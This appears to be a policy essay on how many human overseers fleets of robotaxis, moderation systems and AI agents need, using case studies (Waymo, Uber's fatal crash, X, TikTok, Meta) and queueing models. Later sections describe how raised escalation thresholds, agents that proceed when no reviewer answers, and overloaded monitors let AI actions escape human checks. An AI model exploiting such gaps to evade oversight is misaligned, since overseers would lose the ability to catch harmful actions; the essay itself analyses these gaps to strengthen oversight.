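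A new reporting duty has a similar gap. Companies must now report "immobilizations", including how long each one lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. This is an improvement, because the DMV previously learned of such events only from the news and social media. But the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for a remote assistant, and then drives on, apparently doesn't count, so many of the 1,593 stops might never have appeared in the reports.

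The DMV's most powerful new tool is the authority to restrict a company's operations by reducing the number of cars in an area, limiting their hours or requiring a person on board. The company can ask the department to lift the restriction once it has data showing it has fixed the problem. Previously, the DMV's only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now use its new power to keep a fleet from outgrowing the staff who support it, as a staffing ratio does automatically, but it needs evidence and can act only after something has gone wrong.

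### Which rule would have helped

A strict ratio would probably have shortened the queue. Suppose every car asks for help at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car waits one minute for an assistant at a ratio of 1:3 and 21 minutes at 1:43. A ratio limits the delay even when all the cars fail together, which a forecast based on ordinary days is likely to miss.

A ratio of 1:3 would be expensive because it would require up to 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, and most of them would have little to do until the next blackout. Waymo's shared pool provides some of the same protection for less money, because assistants can help whichever city has the most requests. That advantage disappears if several cities have trouble at once or a software fault affects the whole fleet.

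A performance standard for responding to the cars' own requests would address the problem more directly than California's telephone rule, but its effect would depend heavily on how the regulator measured performance. Waymo provides about 1.7 million trips a month, so even if each of the 1,593 long stops had disrupted a different trip, fewer than one trip in a thousand would have been affected. A company could therefore have met a monthly target of 99.9% despite the blackout. The standard would have to apply to the worst hour, and the company would have to show in advance, perhaps in a simulation, that it could meet the standard when the traffic lights went out.

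Stopping by default partly worked. Cars that couldn't determine how to proceed waited, which is usually safer than driving blindly into a junction. But a stopped car can block a fire engine, which is far more serious than annoying a customer with a delayed refund. Pulling over and parking is a better default, and Waymo eventually ordered its fleet to do so, though there isn't always space at the kerb in a traffic jam.

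Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a promising way to combine these approaches. In its letter to Markey, it says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when those staff are stretched. It can also call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. A law could require something similar by limiting how long vehicles may wait for help and making companies shrink their fleets when waits exceed the limit. A robotaxi fleet would shrink slowly, because the vehicles have to finish their journeys and find somewhere to park. A company running software agents could pause half of them in seconds, provided the work could safely wait.

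## Do companies cut oversight staff when no rule stops them?

Several companies have cut staff who check their automated systems when no law set a minimum. Uber removed one of the two people in its self-driving test cars about five months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian. X, TikTok and Meta have all reduced human moderation of what users post. Saving money is an obvious motive, but automation was also improving, so some of the cuts may have been harmless.

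### What an overseer costs

Suppose an overseer costs $60 an hour and an agent costs $2 an hour (all figures in this part are invented). With ten agents per overseer, an hour of one agent's work costs $8, of which $6, or 75%, pays for oversight. With 100 agents per overseer, that hour costs $2.60, of which $0.60, or 23%, pays for oversight.

A company that runs 1,000 agents around the clock saves $5,400 an hour, or about $47 million a year, by moving from 10 agents per overseer to 100. Moving from 100 to 1,000 would save only another $4.7 million a year. The financial incentive to cut oversight is therefore strongest where oversight is most intensive, which is probably where the agents can do the most damage. The incentive also grows as agents get cheaper. If an agent's cost fell to $1 an hour, oversight at 10 agents per overseer would rise to 86% of the total cost.

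Cutting oversight staff is sure to save money, starting with the next month's accounts, but the added risk may not cause an accident for years. Suppose a cut saves $47 million a year but adds a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that does $600 million of damage, a third of which the company would have to pay for. The expected damage is $60 million a year, which is more than the cut saves. But the company's expected share is only $20 million, so it can expect to gain $27 million a year while customers and bystanders bear the rest of the damage. A manager who makes the cut and leaves after three years has a 73% chance of seeing no such accident in that time.

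Companies have commercial reasons to keep overseers. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), TikTok's Alistair Law told British MPs that a safe platform is "a commercial imperative" and that advertisers want to appear somewhere safe. Stricter liability would also help, since a company that expected to pay for all the damage in the example would lose money by cutting overseers. It would still have to estimate the risk correctly, which is difficult when most years pass without an accident.

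### How to tell erosion from efficiency

A smaller staff doesn't prove that a company has given in to this pressure, because its systems may need less human help. Waymo says its cars now make fewer requests for help per mile, and TikTok and Meta say AI has improved their moderation.

Three measurements would help to separate the two explanations. If the system really needs less help, cases should wait no longer for a person than before the cut, and overseers should still catch as many planted test cases (known bad cases slipped into their queue). The escalation rate, for example per thousand tasks, should also have fallen roughly in line with the number of staff, and the company should publish that rate.

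Any of these measures can mislead on its own. Waiting times can stay short because overseers rush. Escalations, like alarms, can fall because a system has become less sensitive, so some test cases need to go through the monitor before reaching overseers. A company that did well on all three measures would have a strong argument that its staff cut was harmless.

### Uber's second operator

In 2017 Uber tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, with two people in each. One sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The other sat alongside with a laptop to follow the car's planned path and record anything unusual. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber gave both jobs to one person that September and October. It had installed a tablet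 that made the recording simpler, and having one person per car allowed it to run more test cars.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. By the time it detected that a collision was imminent, it could not avoid one within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it to leave such emergencies to the operator.

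The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for nearly a third of the trip and looking up about a second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators poorly, and for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It listed two other factors: the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed at an unsafe place, and Arizona had supervised the testing inadequately.

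Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that it makes little sense to treat Uber's part as merely contributory, because the operator had completed the same route 72 times and a loss of vigilance was inevitable. The NTSB itself wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. But the operator streamed a show for the whole trip, which is more than a lapse of attention, and Uber had forbidden operators to use phones.

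A second operator might also have missed the pedestrian, because their job was to look at a laptop. But few people would watch television for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB said the second operator's presence reminded the first of their responsibilities, and concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection while giving the remaining operator more to do.

A second operator might not have prevented phone use, though. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and its cars still had two people in them for about half of that period. The lack of a second operator also doesn't explain why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian, or why Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. And a single crash can't show how much more dangerous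 the one-person cars were on average.

Uber's efficiency argument was partly true, since the tablet made recording easier. But the second person had also helped keep the first one attentive, which the tablet didn't do. Waiting times and escalation rates mean little in a car whose operator has a few seconds to react, so the useful test would have measured attention. Cameras already filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Regularly reviewing a sample of them would have shown whether people working alone watched the road as well as those in pairs.

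After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### X after 2022

Content moderation resembles the oversight of AI agents in that software handles most cases and people handle many of those it can't settle. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, Australia's online safety regulator used its legal powers to ask what had happened to the company's safety staff.

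By the end of May 2023, X had cut its trust and safety staff, including contractors, from 4,062 to 2,849, according to the Associated Press story *X Corp. has slashed 30% of trust and safety staff*. It went from 279 safety engineers to 55, and from 107 directly employed moderators to 51.

Over the same period, X's median time to respond to users' reports of abuse rose by 20% for public posts and 75% for direct messages, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. X relied entirely on users' reports to find hateful conduct in direct messages, so better automated detection can't have made up for the delay there.

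X does badly on waiting times, though the staff cuts may not be the only reason. X also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, and those users may have generated more reports. Still, a company whose moderators are falling behind can hardly argue that they have too little to do. Saving money may not have been the only motive for the cuts, since the new owner also wanted looser moderation.

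These figures are public only because a regulator could demand them. The eSafety Commissioner says several of X's first answers were incorrect, irrelevant or significantly incomplete, even after two deadline extensions.

### TikTok's moderators

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the European Union in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024). Two years later it had 3,738, according to Social Media Today, a fall of 41% despite the addition of 64 in the latest half-year. Its audience grew in the meantime, and the number of EU users per moderator rose from roughly 22,000 in late 2023 to about 51,000 by 2026.

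TikTok has also cut safety jobs at individual sites. It put more than 400 at risk in London in 2025 and cut about 300 in Dublin in 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, reports that the Nashville closure also affected moderation staff.

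TikTok attributed the London cuts to its use of AI, outside contractors and specialist teams. For the July 2026 round, it cited a plan to concentrate staff in fewer places, not AI, so some of the work may have moved. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, accused TikTok of cutting the London jobs to break a union while its revenue was booming. Outsiders can't easily determine TikTok's motives, but they can examine whether moderation got worse.

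TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that in the first half of 2025 the company halved its median response time to government orders, from six hours to three, despite receiving many more of them. It also responded 20 hours faster to "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority under EU law. By then, TikTok had already cut the number of its EU moderators by 26% from the 2023 level. These figures are evidence for the efficiency explanation, but they cover only priority reports, which TikTok may have handled ahead of ordinary users' complaints, and they predate the London and Dublin cuts.

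The evidence on detection is weaker. TikTok told MPs in March 2026 that, of the violating content it removed, it had found 99.3% before any user reported it. That percentage excludes violating content that TikTok didn't remove. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful videos and TikTok removes 900, finding 891 of them before anyone reports them. The figure is 99%, and 100 harmful videos stay online. If TikTok later removes only 500 out of another 1,000, finding 495 of them before a report, the figure is still 99%, but 500 harmful videos stay online.

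Another of TikTok's figures has a similar problem. Automated detection of violations concerning mental and behavioural health rose from 49% in 2023 to 90% in the first half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. If this is the percentage of violations found by TikTok that its software detected, it would rise if the software improved, but also if fewer people were looking for violations.

MPs asked for better evidence and didn't get it. In November 2025, TikTok wrote that its own analysis showed AI would have a "positive impact on user safety", but it didn't share the data or its risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). At the March hearing, the committee's chair asked whether there was more misinformation on TikTok than a year earlier. Law began to answer with the rate of automated removals but would have had to check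 the rest.

Some outside evidence suggests that TikTok misses a lot of hate speech. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with platforms, reviewed TikTok decisions to leave reported hate speech online and overturned 83% of them. But people mostly appeal against decisions that look wrong, so this isn't a general error rate. The figure also covers only one year, April 2025 to March 2026, so it can't show whether TikTok got worse as it cut staff.

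Human moderators still matter when software does most of the moderation. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The remaining removals could number as many as 5.6 million.

A company can also keep all its moderators but give each one more to check. Hansard's *TikTok* records a member of the House of Lords saying that one British moderator had been told to check 1,200 videos a day. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, that allows 24 seconds per video.

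TikTok may well have become more efficient, but it has not shown that it catches as much harmful content with fewer people.

### Meta's better yardstick

Meta is making a similar change. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that the company would soon rely less on contractors. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, says that language models have replaced people for about half of all review requests. Meta plans to raise that share to more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, which should save it billions of dollars annually.

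Meta disputes that cost is the reason. It says that in its tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. This comparison is much closer to a test with planted cases than anything TikTok has offered. But Meta ran the tests itself, and the results are averages, which could hide poor performance in less common languages.

Some Meta employees told the Guardian that the company has cut oversight staff, leaving some teams with only half or two-thirds of their former numbers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. That would count against Meta on waiting times, but the employees gave no figures for those.

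Meta also publishes an estimate of "prevalence", the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. Meta samples what users view, so the estimate includes violations that moderators and software missed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says prevalence was stable in most categories at the end of 2025, which provides a baseline from before the 2026 cuts.

Meta plans to use AI to help produce its next prevalence estimates, so its measurement method will change at the same time as its staffing. Even a small change in method can affect the estimates. The estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If prevalence falls in 2026, outsiders won't know whether there is less harmful content or the AI is labelling it differently.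 Meta could address this by having people label part of each sample the old way for a year or two.

### Fewer people per AI agent

There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a company dismissing people whose job was to oversee AI agents. The closest is a plan at Meta that Reuters uncovered in August 2026. Under the plan, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, "virtual workers" would have done much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with smaller groups of people overseeing them. Many teams would have shrunk by 60%. The employees removed would mostly have been people who did the work themselves, not overseers of agents. Still, the plan suggests that a company may assign few overseers from the start rather than dismiss them later.

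Oversight can also become thinner without any job losses. A company that keeps 40 overseers while growing from 1,000 agents to 4,000 cuts its oversight per agent by three-quarters. Uber did something similar when it spread its operators over more cars. At Anthropic, agents' working hours have grown rapidly. That doesn't mean oversight there got worse, but a staff count couldn't show whether it had.

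A regulator would therefore need to know how much work agents do as well as how many people oversee them. EU law offers a partial model. Large platforms must publish how many moderators they have and, according to the European Commission, the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. A similar rule for companies that run agents would have to cover harmful actions that nobody caught, which a company can estimate only by auditing random samples or planting test cases.

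## How many overseers does a fleet need?

The number of overseers a fleet needs depends on how often its agents ask for help, how long a person takes to handle each request, and how long a request can safely wait. Telephone companies developed much of the math for this about a century ago to decide how many operators a switchboard needed, and robotics researchers arrived at a simpler version in the early 2000s.

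### How many robots one person can run

Suppose a robot can work alone for nine minutes before it needs attention, and a person takes one minute to give it new instructions. During those nine minutes the person can instruct nine other robots, so one person can run ten. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

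Neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. It depends on the task as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that rolls in a chosen direction until it meets a tree or a rock. With more obstacles, the robot stops sooner and its fan-out drops. An AI agent would similarly need help less often when answering questions about opening hours than when handling disputed bills, so a fan-out measured on one job is a poor guide to the other.

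A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach an obstacle. Its fan-out goes up even though it gets less done. An AI company could also raise its agents' fan-out by slowing them down, which might be worthwhile where safety matters more than speed.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with simulated robots. They first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck, but people left robots alone for much less time than this. People redirected the robots before they got stuck, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Overseers who distrust their AI agents would probably step in early too.

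Interaction time is easy to underestimate because, in Olsen and Wood's experience, giving the command takes up little of it. A person first has to notice which robot needs help, recall what it was doing and work out what has gone wrong. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, since there are more to check and choose between. The formula treats interaction time as fixed, so it increasingly overestimates how many robots one person can oversee as the fleet grows.

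The formula also leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting for help. According to *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007), it assumes that two vehicles never need help at once, that the person is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and that the person always turns to the right vehicle. Nehme and Cummings conclude that these assumptions can't hold.

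Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how waiting affects the number of drones one person can control. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Drones sometimes waited because the person was busy with another one, but most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, happened because the person hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula for how many drones one person can control, the estimate fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software.

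The 36% applied to the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. People struggled most with software that recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped noticing drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

A screen that lists every waiting escalation should prevent some of this, since overseers don't have to search for the agent that needs them. But an agent that goes wrong without triggering an escalation can go unnoticed, like a drone nobody is looking at.

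Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older formulas for fan-out are too optimistic, partly because neglect time mixes the machine's abilities with the person's habits. A model that measured them separately predicted fan-out better in three experiments. Perkins also found that commanding robots in groups let one person run more of them, but made individual robots harder to observe and direct.

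Better software for supervising coding agents seems to involve a similar trade-off. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 16 developers completed more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them when they used an interface designed for supervising several agents. But some felt less familiar with the code once the software did the tracking, and the interface did not measurably improve their sense of control. A company could fairly cite such results to justify giving each overseer more agents, but a regulator should also ask whether the overseers could still take over.

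### Why ten hours of work needs more than ten people

In another invented fleet, 1,000 agents together send 120 escalations an hour, and an overseer spends five minutes on each. On average, each agent escalates once every 500 minutes and works alone for 495 of them. The fan-out is 495 ÷ 5 + 1, or 100 agents per overseer, so the fleet apparently needs ten overseers. Calculating from the workload gives the same answer, because 120 cases at five minutes each make ten hours of work every hour.

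Ten people would be enough if a case arrived exactly every 30 seconds and took exactly five minutes. But real cases arrive in clumps. In quiet spells a few overseers have nothing to do, and they can't save that time for busy spells, when all ten are busy and a queue forms. They have no spare time to clear it, so although the queue may empty now and then, the average backlog keeps growing over the weeks.

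The earlier estimate of 30 people for the customer-service company, to handle 30 hours of escalation work each hour, was wrongly based on cases arriving evenly. With random arrivals, the company would need about 34 people to keep the average wait to one minute.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes such a system with three numbers. The arrival rate, λ, is how many cases come in per hour, here 120. The service rate, μ, is how many cases one overseer can finish per hour, here 12. The number of overseers on duty is c. Utilisation, the share of the overseers' working time spent on cases, is λ ÷ (c × μ). With 10 overseers it is 100%, and with 14 it is 71%.

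Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, applies a standard queueing formula to escalations:

average wait = P ÷ (c × μ − λ)

The bottom part of the fraction is the team's spare capacity in cases per hour. P is the chance that a new case has to wait because every overseer is busy. It comes from the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone traffic. If a is the amount of work in full-time workloads (λ ÷ μ, here ten), then

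P = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The terms before the final X are the relative likelihoods that the team has no cases, one case, two cases and so on, up to one fewer than the number of overseers, which leaves at least one overseer free. X is the relative likelihood that every overseer is busy.

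With 11 overseers, X is about 27,560 and the other terms add up to about 12,840, so P is 68%. The team can finish 132 cases an hour and receives 120, which leaves spare capacity for 12 an hour. Dividing 0.68 by 12 gives 0.057 hours, so the average wait is about 3.4 minutes.

| Overseers on duty | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Cases that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
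| 10 | 100% | close to 100% | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 3.4 minutes | 25% |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 67 seconds | 6% |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 29 seconds | 1.4% |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 13 seconds | 0.3% |

Cutting from 14 overseers to 13 adds 16 seconds to the average wait. Cutting from 12 to 11 saves the same wages but adds more than two minutes, and the next cut makes the queue unmanageable. A manager who has made several harmless cuts could therefore badly underestimate the effect of the next one.

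The number of overseers needed for this workload also depends on whether the agent's action is held until someone reviews it. Eleven may be plenty if each escalation is a refund that the payment software holds for approval, since a wait of 3.4 minutes then does no harm. But if the agent keeps working in the meantime, even the 13-second wait with 14 overseers could be too long.

### What makes the waits longer

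The example assumes that an overseer can finish one case and start the next immediately. Saephan and Sadler (2025) make the same assumption, which they call unrealistic, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a NASA study of one remote pilot making radio calls for several air taxis. In their simulations, going from four aircraft to twelve raised the share of time the pilot was busy from 28% to 80% and the average wait for a call from 6 seconds to 56. Tripling the number of aircraft thus made the wait about nine times as long, even with no time allowed for switching between them.

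Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure switching time either, because their software recorded when a person selected a drone but not when the person understood its situation. Suppose an overseer of the 1,000 agents needs one minute to understand what an agent was doing, in addition to the five minutes for the decision. The total then rises from ten workloads to twelve, and the average wait with 14 overseers rises from 13 seconds to 87.

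Review times also vary, and the Erlang C formula assumes a particular pattern, with many short cases and a few long ones. The average wait would be roughly half as long if every case took exactly five minutes, and much longer if a few cases took hours, because everything behind them would have to wait.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that AI can cause this problem even when it saves time on average. In the paper's model, a person checks AI's work quickly, but some mistakes get past the check and need long repairs later. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one employee receives eight tasks an hour and does each by hand in exactly six minutes. The paper's formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes. Then suppose AI drafts the work and the employee checks each draft in three minutes, but one draft in 40 leads to 80 minutes of repairs. The average time per task falls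 from six minutes to five, yet the average wait triples to 36 minutes. A company that reported only its average review time would appear to have become more efficient.

Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking and repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand. They model the whole team as a single server with a fixed capacity, so they can't show what happens when only one senior person can do the repairs. Waits would probably be longer in that case.

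Assuming random arrivals is also optimistic for software agents, because many copies can need help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. If escalations in the example double to 240 an hour, 14 overseers can finish only 168, so they fall behind by 72 cases an hour. After an hour, a new case waits about 26 minutes. If escalations then fall back to 120 an hour, the queue shrinks by 48 cases an hour and takes another hour and a half to clear.

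### Why one fleet can report two ratios

Keeping fourteen overseers on duty around the clock takes 2,352 hours of work a week. If we assume each employee spends 34 hours a week handling cases, after holidays, sickness, training and breaks, the company must employ about 69 overseers. It could accurately report either one overseer on duty for every 71 agents or one employed overseer for every 14 agents.

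A rule that required a 1:20 ratio of overseers to agents without specifying which overseers count could therefore be either far stricter or more lenient than the fleet's current staffing. A company could also satisfy a rule that counted all employed overseers by scheduling most of them during the day and only two at night. The number of overseers on duty at each hour is more useful, and the company's shift records should contain it.

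Even a carefully defined ratio has different effects on large and small fleets. A company with one overseer and 71 agents of the same kind has the same 1:71 ratio and 71% utilisation as a team of 14 overseers, but its average wait is 12.5 minutes instead of 13 seconds. This is because a new case must wait whenever the only overseer is busy, while in a team of 14 somebody is usually free.

A ratio strict enough to protect the small company's customers from long waits would make the large company employ people it doesn't need. Small companies could shorten the waits by sharing a team of overseers, but those overseers would have to understand several companies' agents.

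The number of agents is an indirect measure of work. Saephan and Sadler note that NASA's working group on the subject thinks workload depends on how many exceptions need a person, not on the number of aircraft. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, makes a similar distinction in a simulation of software teams. Developers have to spend time supervising some of the simulated agents, while others, such as those that review code, run without supervision. Herbold searched for the cheapest team in 432 scenarios and found no single team structure that suited them all, though the study measured cost rather than safety.

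### When staffing decides what people see

The example so far treats 120 escalations an hour as fixed, but the company can change that number by moving its escalation threshold. Besanson argues that the company can't set the threshold separately from its staffing, because when overseers are busy nearly all the time, even a small increase in cases makes the wait much longer.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a company test its monitoring on cases that experts have labelled, choose a threshold, and then work out how many cases a day the monitoring will send to people. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces ten cases a day from 1,000 daily actions and 10,000 from a million.

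Some companies already adjust escalation to suit their staffing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose staff can change its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when the team is short-handed. This may be sensible for restaurant bookings, but in riskier work it means that a shortage of overseers leads to fewer checks instead of longer queues.

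Suppose the company with 1,000 agents halves its overseers from 14 to seven and raises the threshold so that only 60 cases an hour reach them. Utilisation is still 71%, and the average wait is 49 seconds. These figures look respectable, but they don't show whether the 60 cases an hour that no longer reach a person are trivial or important.

In several recent models, this adjustment is the right one, up to a point. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a system that gives each task a risk score and sends those above a threshold to people. The optimal policy in their model raises the threshold as the queue grows, because each further case delays everyone behind it. It lowers the threshold when the AI becomes less reliable, because a given score then means more danger. These adjustments conflict when the AI gets worse while the queue is already long. *Oversight Has a Capacity*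 gives another reason for caution about a low threshold: in its model, reviewers become less reliable as escalations accumulate.

Wang and Rachev also prove that beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold works. In the example, 14 overseers can finish at most 168 cases an hour. If a faulty update means that 200 an hour really need a person, the company must either let at least 32 an hour through unchecked or accept a growing backlog. Their model takes the flow of work as given, but a company can also pause agents. If it paused 400 of the 1,000, the flow would fall back to about 120 cases an hour, which the team can handle.

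*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead proposes that an institution reviewing AI output fix the total time its reviewers spend, for example 100 hours a week, and limit what enters the queue so that each review can remain thorough. If demand keeps growing under a fixed cap, the share of cases that people review falls towards zero. That is tolerable if the cases left out of the queue don't go ahead. If a company's agents act on those cases anyway, the company has very little oversight, even though its reviewers are not overworked.

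A long queue can also delay improvements to the threshold itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of AI systems that pass difficult questions to experts, points out that the system learns the expert's answer only after the question reaches the front of the queue. The study therefore treats the cost of asking as changing with the queue, whereas much earlier research treated it as fixed.

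Agents can sometimes reduce the queue without hiding anything. Wang, Liu and Wang model several agents that share one person. Each agent can search existing records for a missing fact, work on other parts of its task, or ask the person, and it can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. Coordinating these choices across all the agents cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The tests used 864 artificial cases with only three or four tasks each, and the model assumes that whatever an agent finds is correct. Real agents sometimes find the wrong answer in the records, and if they then withdraw the question, nobody corrects the mistake.

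### What a regulator could measure

Reid and colleagues warn that overseers can be overwhelmed long before a failure reveals it, so a regulator shouldn't wait for accidents. It could instead ask for five measures, although a company could make any one of them look good without making its agents safer.

The slowest waits matter more than the average. For each type of case, the company would record the time from the escalation to the overseer's decision, and report the slowest 1% of these times in the busiest hour of the month. It would compare them with the time it has before the harm becomes hard to undo, which Besanson calls the "reversibility window". With 11 overseers in the example, the average wait is 3.4 minutes, but about four cases an hour wait longer than 15 minutes. If the window is 15 minutes, about a hundred decisions a day are late.

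A default stop should catch those late cases, provided it refuses the action. Besanson points out that if an agent instead goes ahead when nobody answers, it no longer needs approval when the team is busiest. The company should count every case that ran out of time, since leaving these cases out would make the waits look shorter. It also has a reason to overstate the window, so the regulator would need to see how the company estimated it.

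Utilisation is the time overseers spend on cases divided by their time on duty, and can be calculated from the same logs. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies found that people perform significantly worse above 70% utilisation. Saephan and Sadler add that performance suffers below 40%, when people have too little to do. By that standard, 14 overseers for the example fleet is slightly too few and 15 would be about right. But this evidence comes from people controlling vehicles and air traffic, and Saephan and Sadler doubt that one range suits every job.

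Average utilisation can also hide overload. Four hours at 100% and four at 40% average 70% for the shift, which looks acceptable. Rushing also lowers utilisation. If the 14 overseers halved the time they spent on each case, their utilisation would fall from 71% to 36%, and the company could claim that it had too many staff.

Review time per case helps to expose rushing. The company would report the full range of times for each type of case, along with how often overseers approved something without opening the evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording these approvals and warns that no single minimum review time suits all work. Ten seconds may be enough for an experienced overseer to spot a duplicate invoice, but would be alarming for a change to a bank's payment code. Long reviews aren't necessarily careful either, since the overseer may be waiting for a slow system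 to load or may have stepped away.

Planted test cases measure whether overseers catch bad actions, which the other figures can't show. A company would add them at random times, including the busiest hours, and report the share that overseers stopped. Small samples are unreliable. If overseers catch 18 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, while catching 180 out of 200 narrows the range to 85% to 94%. In the example, a company that planted one case for every 50 real ones would reach 200 in about three and a half days. The results will still overstate the detection rate if overseers learn to recognise the tests, or if the planted cases are easier than real ones.

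The last measure is surge reserve, the extra work a team can take on at short notice. Fourteen overseers can finish 168 cases an hour, 40% more than the usual 120. A company can calculate its reserve from its records, but a drill would be more convincing. As long as real cases kept priority, the company could add old cases to the queue without warning and time how long the team took to catch up.

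People on call add less reserve than they seem to. Suppose seven more overseers join the team an hour after escalations double. The team of 21 can then finish 252 cases an hour while 240 come in, so it needs six hours to clear the 72 cases that built up before the extra people joined. The on-call overseers may not come at all if they work for a contractor that has promised them to several companies, and a fault in a widely used AI model could make all those companies call them in at the same time.

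Pausing half the agents would bring escalations back to 120 an hour almost immediately, and the original 14 overseers could clear the backlog in an hour and a half. This assumes that the remaining agents don't need more help than before and that the paused work can wait. If a company has shown in a drill that both are true, a regulator could reasonably count the pause as part of the company's reserve and require fewer people on call.

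## Do more reviewers catch more errors?

An overseer can answer every escalation on time and still approve dangerous actions. Hiring another overseer reduces these mistakes only if the newcomer notices things that colleagues miss, or if a lighter workload makes everyone more careful.

### Why people miss things

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals on long watches. He asked people to watch a clock-like dial for two hours. Its hand moved in regular steps but occasionally jumped twice as far, and they had to report each double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour than during it. Someone who watches AI agents for a whole shift has a similar job, so dividing the shift into short turns would probably help, but it would take more people.

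People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment modelled on baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Extra staff can't fix this, because if one escalation in a hundred is dangerous, each of ten overseers sees the same proportion of dangerous cases as a single overseer would. Planted test cases help more, because they raise the proportion of bad cases each overseer sees.

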